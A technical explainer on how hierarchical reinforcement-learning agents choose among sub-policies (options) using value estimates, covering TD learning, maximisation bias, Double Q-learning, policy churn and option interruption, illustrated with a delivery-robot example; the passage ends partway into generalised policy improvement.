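# How learned agents choose among competing sub-policies, and the role of value estimates

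## What are sub-policies, and what is a value estimate?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn numerical rewards. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. It observes its situation, acts, receives a reward (often zero) and meets a new situation. Training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Many agents end up with several ways of behaving. A household robot can fetch things and can also drive back to its charger, but it cannot do both at once, so it needs a way to choose between them. Predictions of future reward often play a part in that choice. These predictions can be wrong, and whether an error matters depends on where it occurs, as a small example below shows.

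### Rewards, returns and values

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state *s* and the agent takes an action *a*. One step later the environment supplies a reward *r* and a new state *s′*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state.

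The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the next action, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward on the 2nd step is multiplied by γ, and one on the 8th step by γ⁷. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says discounting keeps an endless sum finite and favours rewards that come soon. He also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which makes the value of γ less arbitrary. An agent with a discount of 0.9 then behaves as if it had about ten steps left, and one with 0.95 about twenty.

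Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the return varies from run to run. Values are averages over that variation (E stands for the expected, or average, amount):

- State value: V(s) = E[G, starting in s and following π]
- Action value: Q(s, a) = E[G, starting in s, taking a, and following π afterwards]
- Advantage: Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The average advantage, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each action, is exactly zero because V is the average of the Q-values under the same weights.

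All three quantities depend on the policy as well as the state. For example, the top of an icy hill has a higher value for a driver who can brake than for one who can't. Theorists also define an optimal value, V*(s), which is the most that any policy could get from the state. It is easy to confuse this with the value under a particular policy. "True value" here means the value under the agent's actual policy, mistakes included.

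Values also satisfy a recursive equation, the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r₁ + γV(s′)]. It says that the value of a state is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Most rules for learning values use this equation.

An agent almost never has access to its true values. Instead, it has value estimates, which are numbers produced by a table or neural network that training has fitted to experience. The true value depends on the agent's behavior and its environment, and for a given behavior it is the same whether or not the agent estimates it.

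### Sub-policies and options

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describe the field's basic move as splitting one policy into a library of sub-policies plus a mechanism for invoking them. A sub-policy is a rule for acting that covers part of the agent's behaviour and can be in control for one or more steps. The exact version of the idea comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, who defined an *option* as a package of three things:

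- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- an internal policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a termination rule β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arrival there.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. An engineer might write the docking policy only for places from which the robot can see the charger. Those places make up the start set, and β is 1 at the dock and anywhere the charger is out of sight, so the option ends when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger. In the basic definition, β depends only on the current state, but a rule such as "stop after 20 steps" depends on how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose decisions may depend on everything since the option began.

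A single action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step. An agent can therefore compare "turn left once" with "drive to the depot" as choices in the same list.

The selector, which Sutton and colleagues call a policy over options, chooses which option to run. In the standard arrangement, known as call-and-return, it picks an option whose start set contains the current state. The option's internal policy then chooses every action, and after each step the termination rule determines whether the option continues. When the option stops, the selector picks again. The running option also ends when the episode ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses essentially this definition.

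Researchers often leave some parts out. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) drops the start set, so any option can begin anywhere. Other researchers replace a learned termination rule with a fixed number of steps or a constant chance of stopping. A 1/8 chance at every step gives an average run of eight steps. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that hierarchical agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data typically choose a sub-policy again at every time step. These agents need no termination rule, but they don't commit to a course of action.

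The terminology is also inconsistent. Sutton and colleagues had earlier used "macro-actions", "behaviors" and "subcontrollers" for sub-policies, and "skill" is common today. The selector is called a "controller" in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* and a "router" in *When Do Options Help?* (2026).

Values carry over to options with one change, which is that an option takes time. If option *o* runs for k steps and stops in state s′, then

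Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where k may itself be random. The first k terms are what the agent collects while the option runs. The last term is the value of being back with the selector in s′, discounted by the whole duration. So the value of an option depends partly on how well the agent chooses afterwards, and an option can lose value because the selector has become worse, with no change to the option itself.

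The same calculation can be done one step at a time. Klissarov and colleagues write the value of arriving in s′ with option *o* still active as (1 − β)Q(s′, o) + βV(s′). The option continues with probability 1 − β, and otherwise control returns to the higher-level policy. The advantage of an option is again Q(s, o) − V(s). *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes this difference, for an option already under way, as the gain from staying with it compared with choosing again.

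### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a depot with one parcel. Sub-policy A takes the parcel to a locker round the corner and earns a reward of 6 on the 2nd step. Sub-policy B takes it to the customer's door and earns 10 on the 8th step. All other rewards are zero, nothing is random, and delivery ends the episode. Written as options, both sub-policies have the depot as their start set and stop only on delivery.

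With a discount of 0.9, A is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.40 and B is worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. A greedy selector, which always takes the option with the highest estimate, picks A if its estimates are right. With a discount of 0.95, the values are 5.70 and 6.98, so it picks B. The break-even discount is about 0.918. The choice changes because the agent's objective penalizes delay less at the higher discount, even though the streets and the parcel are the same.

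Now keep the discount at 0.9 and put errors into the estimates.

| Case | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.9, estimates correct | 5.40 | 4.78 | A |
| Discount 0.95, estimates correct | 5.70 | 6.98 | B |
| Discount 0.9, both estimates 2 too high | 7.40 | 6.78 | A |
| Discount 0.9, B alone 15% too high | 5.40 | 5.50 | B |

Adding 2 to both estimates doesn't change the choice, even though the error is 37% of A's true value and 42% of B's. Overestimating B alone by 15%, an error of only 0.72, reverses the choice, as would any overestimate above about 13%. A greedy choice depends only on which estimate is highest. The average accuracy of an agent's value estimates is therefore a poor guide to how well it chooses, because an estimator can be badly off everywhere and still rank the options perfectly, while a fairly accurate one can rank them wrongly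 when their values are close.

The true values were close here, which also limits the loss. The robot that wrongly takes B gets a true value of 4.78, which is 0.62 less than the 5.40 it could have had. Errors most easily flip choices between options of similar value, where a wrong choice matters least, though a large enough error can flip any choice. A greedy rule also ignores the size of the gap between estimates. In an example tabulated by Murphy, it treats estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 just as it treats 1 and 9, whereas softer selection rules choose each of the close pair about equally often.

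In the table, a robot with a discount of 0.95 and correct estimates goes to the customer's door, and so does a robot with a discount of 0.9 that overrates B. The first is doing exactly what its objective favours and the second is making a mistake, but someone who only watched them leave the depot could not tell them apart.

The advantages depend on how often the robot picks A and B. At a discount of 0.9, if it picks them equally often, the depot's value is 5.09, and A has an advantage of +0.31 and B of −0.31. If it always picks A, the depot's value rises to 5.40, so A's advantage falls to zero and B's to −0.62. A is no worse than before, but its advantage is zero because the depot's value now equals A's value.

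Values must also come from the same state to be comparable. After two steps along B's route, six steps remain and continuing is worth 5.90, more than A was worth at the depot. This does not justify choosing B at the start, where it was worth 4.78.

This comparison depends on the assumption that delivery ends the episode. Suppose instead that each delivery immediately returned the robot to the depot with a new parcel, forever. B would then delay every later delivery by eight steps, and A by only two. At a discount of 0.95, always choosing A would be worth about 58 and always choosing B about 21, so A would win at both discounts. The difference from the one-parcel version comes from the term γᵏV(s′), which is zero when delivery ends the episode.

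### Who chooses, and when the values count

In an agent with explicit selection, a separate component picks the sub-policy, and the agent keeps that choice in memory until the sub-policy returns control. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active sub-policy, or option, as part of the agent's state. The agent has to store it because physical position alone does not determine the next action. Sutton and colleagues give the example of one option for picking up an object and another for putting it down, which may require different actions in the same intermediate position. An engineer can read the active option directly or overwrite it.

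In implicit selection, a single network turns observations into actions, and the choice between sub-policies happens somewhere in its computation rather than in a separate selector. A delivery robot of this kind might go to the locker on some days and to the door on others, as consistently as if it had two options and a selector, even though its designers built neither. An investigator who calls one of these behaviours "sub-policy A" therefore has to justify that description, and the boundary between A and B may be debatable. Implicit selection can also occur within explicit selection, since an explicitly chosen sub-policy may be a large network with competing behaviours of its own.

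Some agents use value estimates to choose actions, while others use them only during training. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, so a change to an estimate can immediately change behaviour. Other methods train a policy that produces action probabilities directly. Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* that such a policy can act without using a value function, though a value function may still help to train it. In actor-critic methods, a network called the actor chooses actions, and a network called the critic estimates values to train the actor. After training, an engineer can switch off a separate critic without changing how the actor behaves.

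The effect of a 15% overestimate of B on the delivery robot therefore depends on how the robot uses the estimate. If the selector uses the estimates to choose at the depot, the error sends the robot to the customer's door, and correcting it sends the robot back to the locker on later trips. In an actor-critic robot that has finished training, the same error in the critic doesn't affect where the robot goes. But an error present during training could have taught the actor to prefer B, and correcting the critic afterwards would not change that preference unless training resumed.

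Either kind of selection can go with either use of values. An explicit selector may compare option values, or it may be an actor trained by a critic. A single network may also be an actor, or it may output a Q estimate for every joystick move in a video game and choose the move with the highest estimate. In that last case, the network uses the values of single moves at every step, but it need not contain any estimate of a whole sub-policy's value.

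## How are value estimates learned, and where do errors enter?

An agent learns its values from experience, and most methods for doing this repeat one small correction:

estimate ← estimate + α[target − estimate]

The target is a new estimate of the true value, computed from what the agent has just experienced. The step size α, such as 0.1, sets how far the current estimate moves towards the target. A table stores a separate estimate for each state, so a correction affects only that state. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so changing them to correct one estimate shifts others too. Learning rules differ mainly in how they compute the target, and each kind of target has its own kind of error.

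### Whole returns and single steps

Monte Carlo learning uses the return itself as the target. The agent waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and updates:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

For a policy that isn't changing, this target is right on average, and its errors are random. In the delivery robot example, with a discount of 0.9, suppose customers are home only 80% of the time. A door delivery earns 12.5 if the customer is home and nothing otherwise. The average reward is still 10, so sub-policy B (the door) is still worth 4.78, against 5.40 for sub-policy A (the locker). But a single trip with B now returns either 5.98 or 0. If the robot averages the returns of its first five trips with B, there is a 33% chance that all five customers were home, which would make it wrongly rate B above A. After ten trips, the chance is 11%. The typical error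 of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of returns, so halving the error takes four times as many trips.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It updates after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, written δ. The target comes from the Bellman equation, but uses the agent's own estimate V(s′) in place of all rewards after the first, which is called bootstrapping. The target includes the randomness of only one step, so it is usually much less noisy than a full return. But if V(s′) is too high by 1, the target is too high by γ, and repeating the same step won't fix this until something corrects V(s′).

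Bootstrapping also makes estimates slow to reflect distant rewards. If the robot starts with every estimate at zero and always takes B, its first successful trip changes only the estimate for the last state before the door. The second changes the estimate for the state before that, and the depot's estimate doesn't change until the eighth successful trip, whereas Monte Carlo learning changes it after the first.

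### Sarsa and Q-learning

An agent that chooses by comparing values needs an estimate for each action. Sarsa, which takes its name from the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′, applies the TD idea to action values:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's behaviour, including its exploratory moves. Its estimates have the bootstrapping error of TD learning, plus some extra noise because a′ may be chosen at random. A variant, Expected Sarsa, removes that noise by averaging Q(s′, a′) over the policy's action probabilities.

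Q-learning replaces the next action with the best-looking one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, describe it as the special case of Expected Sarsa in which the policy being evaluated is the greedy one. An agent can therefore learn about greedy behaviour while exploring, or from old recorded experience. The price is a mismatch whenever the agent isn't greedy. At a junction with one move worth 10 and another worth 0, a robot that picks between them at random one time in ten has a true value of 9.5, but Q-learning uses 10. A more troublesome error comes from taking a maximum over noisy numbers, to which most of the corrections below respond.

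### Updates for sub-policies that last several steps

Q-learning extends directly to options. When option *o* has run for k steps and stopped in s′, the agent updates

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

with the maximum taken over the options that can start in s′. The reward at the customer's door now reaches the depot's estimate for B on the first successful trip. An error in the estimates at s′ also counts for less, because the rule multiplies it by γᵏ, which is 0.43 for an eight-step option at a discount of 0.9. On the other hand, eight steps of driving produce a single update of a single option, and the noise of all eight rewards goes into it.

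Sutton and colleagues also described a way to get more out of the same experience, called intra-option learning. It works from single steps. It uses the earlier formula for arriving in s′ with option *o* still active, with the highest option estimate in place of V(s′):

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′))Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

The agent then updates

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o)]

for *every* option whose internal policy would have taken the same action in s, whichever option was actually running. If the routes to the locker and the door both begin with a left turn, one left turn updates the estimates for A and B together. An agent can even learn the value of an option that it has never run, as long as other behaviour happens to cover the same actions. (If an option picks its actions by chance, the agent must also allow for how likely that option was to pick the one taken.) The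 drawback is that the rule bootstraps at every step, so errors in intermediate estimates enter that the k-step rule would have skipped.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Actor-critic methods need advantages to train the actor. The usual recipe is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. It adds up TD errors along the agent's path, with shrinking weights:

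Advₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first TD error remains, so the estimate depends heavily on the critic. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, because each V(sₜ₊₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the observed return minus V(sₜ), a Monte Carlo estimate with all its noise.

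Raising λ reduces how much of the critic's error about the next state enters the advantage estimate. If the critic overrates the next state, sₜ₊₁, by 1 and is right everywhere else, the first TD error is γ too high and the second is 1 too low. The second is weighted by γλ, so the advantage is too high by γ − γλ, or γ(1 − λ). At λ = 0.95, about 5% of the critic's error enters the advantage, compared with nearly all of it at λ = 0. An error in V(sₜ) shifts the advantage of every action in that state by the same amount, whatever λ is, so it doesn't change how the actions rank.

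The critic then trains towards the target V(sₜ) + Advₜ, where V(sₜ) is its estimate from before the update. This target combines observed rewards with the critic's earlier predictions for later states, so a small training error does not necessarily mean that the value estimates are accurate.

### Why the maximum comes out too high

Suppose several choices in a state all have the same true value q, and the agent's estimate of each is q plus an independent error that averages zero. Each estimate is unbiased on its own. The maximum isn't, because it picks out whichever error happens to be largest. For two choices with errors e₁ and e₂,

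max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2

The larger of two estimation errors equals their average plus half the gap between them. If each error averages zero, the first term also averages zero, but the second is never negative, so the larger error is positive on average. This is called maximisation bias. If the errors are independent and standard normal (bell-shaped, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the expected maximum is 1/√π, or about 0.56, with 2 choices, 1.03 with 4 and 1.42 with 8. Doubling the errors doubles these figures.

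Overestimation can occur even when the choices are not equally good. If the robot's estimates for A and B have independent standard normal errors around true values of 5.40 and 4.78, the larger estimate averages 5.71. The robot picks B about a third of the time, so the true value of its choice averages 5.20. On average, the larger estimate therefore exceeds the true value of A by 0.31 and the true value of the robot's choice by 0.51.

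Having more sub-policies to choose from therefore increases overestimation, even if the extra ones add nothing. For example, one corridor might lead to a room where eight sub-policies can start and another to a room where only two can, with all ten equally good. One step earlier, at a discount of 0.9, Q-learning would overestimate the first corridor's value by 1.28 on average and the second's by 0.51. The difference of 0.77 is larger than the gap between A and B that decided the robot's choice at the depot. The bias is harmful at the choice between corridors. Within each room it does no additional harm, because the noise there would mix up equally good options anyway.

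Bootstrapping then carries the error further back. Each target contains the bias already present in the next state's estimates plus a fresh dose from the maximum, both discounted. If the fresh dose is b at every step of a task that never ends, the total bias B settles where B = γ(B + b), which gives

B = γb/(1 − γ)

With eight equally good actions, standard normal errors and a discount of 0.9, the bias is 12.8. If the agent instead chooses among eight options lasting eight steps each, γ⁸ replaces γ and the bias falls to about 1.1, because the agent takes a maximum an eighth as often. These figures are rough because they assume that errors keep the same spread and are independent from state to state. An agent with a table and a shrinking step size would gradually average the noise away. The figures still show why having more options increases the bias and having longer ones reduces it.

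### Two estimates instead of one

The bias arises because the same noisy numbers both pick the best choice and say how good it is. In Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, the agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and at each step updates one of them at random. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a′)

and the roles swap for Q₂. If the two sets have independent errors, a lucky error in Q₁ may still decide which action wins, but it no longer inflates the figure for that action. The correction overshoots a little. In the example of A and B, the doubled estimate averages 5.20, which is right for what the robot would get by following Q₁ but 0.20 below the value of the best choice. Double Q-learning can therefore underestimate.

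Independent value estimates are hard to get from neural networks. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that learned to play Atari games from the screen, computes its targets with an older copy of its network, called the target network. Double DQN lets the current network pick the action and the target network evaluate it. This adds little computation, but the two networks share most of their errors. Nagarajan and colleagues compared Double DQN's predictions with the discounted returns it then achieved in test play, and found that it still overestimated returns in 56 of 57 Atari games.

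Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions, each with its own targets and its own random samples of past experience. In the main version, these are two output heads on one shared network. Over five training runs per game, the algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. Its overall score, measured relative to human play and with extreme results trimmed, was 31% higher.

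A version with two separate networks reduced overestimation much further, often into underestimation, but its overall gain was smaller, at 23%. Giving each network its own store of experience reduced the bias again but substantially hurt performance in the 11 games tested. More accurate value estimates therefore didn't reliably lead to better play. Splitting the networks and their data also removes useful sharing, which may hurt performance more than the bias did.

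Agents that control simulated robots choose continuous actions, such as the torque on a knee, so they can't list every action and take the maximum. Instead, an actor learns to output actions that the critic rates highly, which favors overrated actions much as taking a maximum does. The actor-critic method DDPG does this with one critic. Its successor, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower of their two estimates into the target, a blunter correction that such agents often use. If the two estimates of an action's value have independent standard normal errors, the lower one averages 0.56 below the true value, just as the higher one averages 0.56 above it.

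In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the result on four simulated walking and running tasks. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true value late in training, and the average score per episode.

| Task | Bias, DDPG (one critic) | Bias, TD3 (lower of two) | Score, DDPG | Score, TD3 |
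|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +428 | −187 | 641 | 3,811 |
| HalfCheetah | +102 | −238 | 9,958 | 10,105 |
| Hopper | +315 | −23 | 1,712 | 3,197 |
| Walker2d | +391 | −82 | 2,063 | 4,360 |

Taking the minimum turned overestimation into underestimation on every task, and scores rose sharply on three of them. On HalfCheetah, though, TD3's estimates were further from the truth than DDPG's, and the two methods scored about the same. TD3 also differs from DDPG in other ways, including less frequent actor updates, so the change in bias can't account for all the gains. One of the less pessimistic methods that these researchers tested had a bias of only −47 on HalfCheetah and scored 12,137, but it also explored differently because it used two actors. They conclude that the best bias depends on the task, and that some optimism helps where it encourages useful exploration.

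### A further bias from repeating the same action

Noise in the value estimates is enough to cause maximisation bias. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of overestimation, the way networks generalise. A typical Q-network turns the screen into a shared internal description and then has a separate output for each action. Two similar screens therefore get similar values for the same action, while the outputs for different actions are less closely tied.

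Suppose an agent took action *a* in state s, earned a positive reward r and arrived in s′, which looks much like s. Training on this recorded step raises Q(s, a) because of the reward, and generalisation raises Q(s′, a) too. The next time the agent replays the step, *a* is more likely to have the highest estimated value in s′, and the target r + γQ(s′, a) is higher, which raises Q(s, a) again. In the extreme case, where the agent keeps replaying this one step and the two values rise together, they converge to r/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.99, a single reward of 1 could therefore produce a value estimate of 100, as though the agent would earn that reward at every step forever.

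The researchers looked for this in the Atari game Alien, which has 18 possible actions. In each batch of 32 recorded steps, they counted how often the next action with the highest estimated value matched the action just taken. If the two were unrelated and every action were equally likely, the count would average about 1.8. The count stayed above that throughout training. This fits their explanation, but a good player of Alien also has reason to keep moving in the same direction down a corridor, so a high count alone doesn't show that the value estimates are wrong.

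Chen, Wang and colleagues obtained better evidence from an intervention. They barred the target from using the same action again after any step with a positive reward. The agent clearly improved on Alien, but the difference was less pronounced on Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, where the agent without the ban sometimes did as well or slightly better. They suggest that Alien's frequent rewards strengthen the self-reinforcing loop, and that where rewards are rare, a little self-reinforcement may strengthen a weak signal. The ban also makes the target too low when repeating the action really is best. They tested only single actions, but a selector with a shared network and one output per sub-policy has the same structure, and could overrate whichever sub-policy has just been rewarded.

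### Values of sub-policies that are still learning

All of these errors can occur even with fixed sub-policies. When the sub-policies are also being trained, their true values change, and an estimate built from past experience describes earlier versions of them.

Suppose B drives poorly at first and takes 12 steps to reach the door, so it is worth 3.14 at the depot. The selector learns this value correctly and settles on A, which is worth 5.40. B keeps practising from other depots and improves until it needs only six steps from this one, which raises its value to 5.90. The selector should now switch to B, but it keeps a separate estimate for each depot and no longer runs B at this one, so the estimate stays at 3.14. With a step size of 0.1, lifting the estimate above 5.40 would take 17 more trips with B, or about 340 trips in all if the selector tries B on one trip in twenty. The same delay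 can leave a sub-policy overrated after it gets worse, but that error is corrected sooner because the selector keeps choosing the sub-policy and updating its estimate.

Learning from recorded experience makes this worse. A stored single step remains valid for one-step Q-learning after the policy changes, because the estimate is for that particular action and the environment still responds to it in the same way. A stored run of an option can become invalid when the option's internal policy changes, because its k rewards and final state came from the old policy and the new one might have produced different ones. Intra-option learning largely avoids the problem if the agent checks each stored step against the current internal policies before using it. Even then, a change in the selector's own choices can make the estimates outdated.

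Agents without any sub-policies show a milder form of this. Nagarajan and colleagues found that Deep Double Q-learning scored lower when they doubled the number of updates per step of play. They suggest that each update tends to change the agent's behaviour substantially, so with fewer updates the memory holds data from fewer and more recent policies. Fewer updates also reuse the same data less, which may have reduced overfitting, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

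### Policy churn

A single update changes an agent's behaviour more than specialists expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) took two widely used Atari agents and checked, over many states from the agents' recorded experience, whether the highest-valued action changed after one update. It changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. The researchers had asked over 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the highest-valued action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but Double DQN needed roughly one.

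In a normal training run of ten million updates, the agent's preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Most of these changes can't be improvements. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the agent's score had stopped rising and was arguably as good as possible.

Schaul and colleagues then removed suspected causes one at a time. Churn remained at a similar level when they trained on Monte Carlo returns, so bootstrapping wasn't the main cause. It also continued when they kept the training data fixed, and most of the swaps were between actions with different effects. Churn dropped dramatically when they froze most of the network so that only a linear final part could learn, and it fell substantially under a method that widens the gap between the best action's value and the others. These results fit the delivery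 robot example, where small errors changed the choice because the values were close. In a deep network, an update on 32 recorded steps also shifts the estimates in states outside that batch, which introduces small errors there.

Churn also helped the agent explore. Agents usually explore by taking an occasional random action, but Double DQN often didn't need to, because its changing preferences already led it to try different actions. When the researchers removed the random actions and also made the agent act on an older copy of its network, updated only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

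Later work treats churn more as a problem to control. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the analysis to agents with a separate policy network, where values and policy both shift in states outside the batch. A shifted policy changes the values the critic has to learn, and shifted values change the policy's next update, so each kind of churn causes more of the other. Nagarajan and colleagues use frozen copies of their networks to pick and evaluate the action in the target, partly because the current network's preferred action changes so often. This improved scores in some games.

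These measurements concern single actions. Churn of the same size could make a greedy selector switch often during training if it chooses a sub-policy again at every step. A selector that commits to an option until the option ends would be exposed to churn only when it chooses.

### Fitting the target and missing the value

A critic can also do well at its training task and still estimate true value poorly. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They trained simulated walking robots with PPO and TRPO, two actor-critic methods that limit how far each update can move the policy. The critics were small networks with two layers of 64 units, trained on GAE-based targets with λ = 0.95 and a discount of 0.99. At several points in training, they compared the critics' predictions with both the critics' training targets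 and the returns the agents actually obtained.

On the experience used for training, the critics' estimates were close to both the targets and the returns. On fresh experience, they were still close to the targets, but their error against the returns was about 50%. The critics had fitted the training returns without learning a value function that generalized to new ones.

This is probably partly because the target contains the old critic's predictions for later states, so an error shared by the old and new critics appears on both sides of the comparison and largely cancels. Some of the 50% may also be noise in the returns, which would remain even with a perfect critic.

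Even these inaccurate critics helped, since agents trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward. In these methods, the critic reduces noise in the actor's updates by subtracting an estimate of the expected reward, and even a rough estimate removes some of that noise. Ilyas and colleagues fitted a far better value function to five million recorded steps, and it reduced the noise much more.

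The finding dates from 2018, and later studies of control agents have qualified it. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) examined whether better critics would help. Periodically during training, its method makes about ten copies of the critic, adds small random changes to the weights of half of them and larger changes to the other half, and keeps whichever version best predicts a batch of recent experience. The method was tested on five simulated robot tasks, with 25 runs per method. The PPO critics chosen this way had consistently lower error than ordinary ones when checked against the returns of 1,000 complete episodes. The agents' returns rose by an average of 26% with PPO, 29% with DDPG and 19% with TD3.

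Marchesini and Amato think this suggests that the gap between theory and practice may be smaller than Ilyas and colleagues had thought, since improving the critic improved the agent, as the theory predicts. The result doesn't show that ordinary critics had become accurate, and the 2025 measurements of TD3 and Double DQN still showed sizeable biases in both control and game agents. A gain for the actor in PPO also doesn't automatically carry over to an agent that chooses by comparing its estimates. In the Atari experiments, the version of Deep Double Q-learning with separate networks had the least overestimation but also the smallest gain.

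## How does an agent built from sub-policies pick one?

When an agent's sub-policies all share one reward, their values are in the same units, so a selector can compare them directly, which it can't do when the sub-policies have separate rewards. Designers still have to decide how often the selector compares the values and what the agent does between comparisons. An estimation error that is harmless under one arrangement can hurt the agent's performance under another.

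### Call-and-return

Under call-and-return, the selector picks one of the options that can start in the current state, usually the one with the highest estimate Q(s, o), and doesn't choose again until that option stops. In Sutton and colleagues' learning experiments, it picked at random one time in ten so that it kept trying other options.

The selector's estimates have no influence while an option is running. When the delivery robot chooses the customer's door, it compares its options once, at the depot, and then drives eight steps. An error in that comparison can waste the whole trip. The selector doesn't use its estimates for the streets along the way, so errors in those don't affect the trip.

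Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent choosing among fixed options in this way faces a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each choice can take a different amount of time. With a table of estimates and enough experience of every option, Q-learning finds the best way of choosing among those options. Even the best way of choosing among them can be much worse than the best possible behaviour. In one of their tests, a simulated agent had to find a goal in the middle of a room, but its options only led to the hallways between rooms. It could only walk from hallway to hallway and sometimes reach the goal by chance. Adding single-step moves to its options solved the problem.

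Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors. It saves an agent from learning the motor control, but it may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. In their view, hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less experience.

### Interrupting an option

An agent can end an option before it finishes. At each step, it can compare Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of letting the selector choose again, and end the option if Q(s, o) is lower.

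Suppose the delivery robot has a discount of 0.95 and meets roadworks two steps into its trip to the door, which is now 16 steps away. Continuing is worth 0.95¹⁵ × 10 = 4.63. If sub-policy A can start from here and the locker is four steps away, switching is worth 0.95³ × 6 = 5.14. A call-and-return robot continues to the door, while an interrupting robot switches to A and gains 0.51 in discounted reward.

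Sutton and colleagues proved that this kind of switching never lowers an agent's value, whatever its selector, if the agent uses the selector's true values. Their interruption theorem compares the original agent with one that stops an option in states where Q(s, o) < V(s). The new agent's value is at least as high in every state, and strictly higher in any state from which it has some chance of reaching an interruption. The proof first considers an agent that interrupts once and then behaves as the original did. This agent does at least as well as the original because the interruption replaces a lower value with a higher one. Applying the same argument to each later interruption gives the full result.

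The theorem depends on the values being true. It also allows the agent to interrupt in only some of the states where switching is better, so wrongly continuing and wrongly switching have different consequences. If the robot overrates the door by 0.6 at the roadworks, it keeps driving and does as well as it would have under call-and-return. But if it overrates the locker enough to turn round on a clear road, it can do worse than under call-and-return. With six steps left on a clear road, continuing is worth 7.74, so the robot would have to overrate the locker by about 2.6 to turn round.

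Interruption can save many steps when the options are crude. In a navigation task, Sutton and colleagues gave the agent seven controllers that each drove straight to a different landmark. The best route under call-and-return took 600 steps because the agent had to visit each landmark on the way. Interruption let it cut the corners and arrive in 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. In another task, one option brought a moving mass to rest at the halfway point and another took it to the target. Call-and-return took 210 steps, and interruption reduced this to 121 because the mass no longer had to stop halfway.

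An agent can pick the highest-valued option at every step, in which case no option needs to last longer than one step. Sutton and colleagues argue that options still help, because an agent may learn the values of a few long options much faster than the optimal values of single actions.

### The best action under any sub-policy

Generalised policy improvement also makes a new choice at each step, but it compares actions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start with sub-policies 1 to n and an action-value estimate for each. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* and then following sub-policy *i* from there on. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate under any sub-policy:

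action in s = the *a* that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

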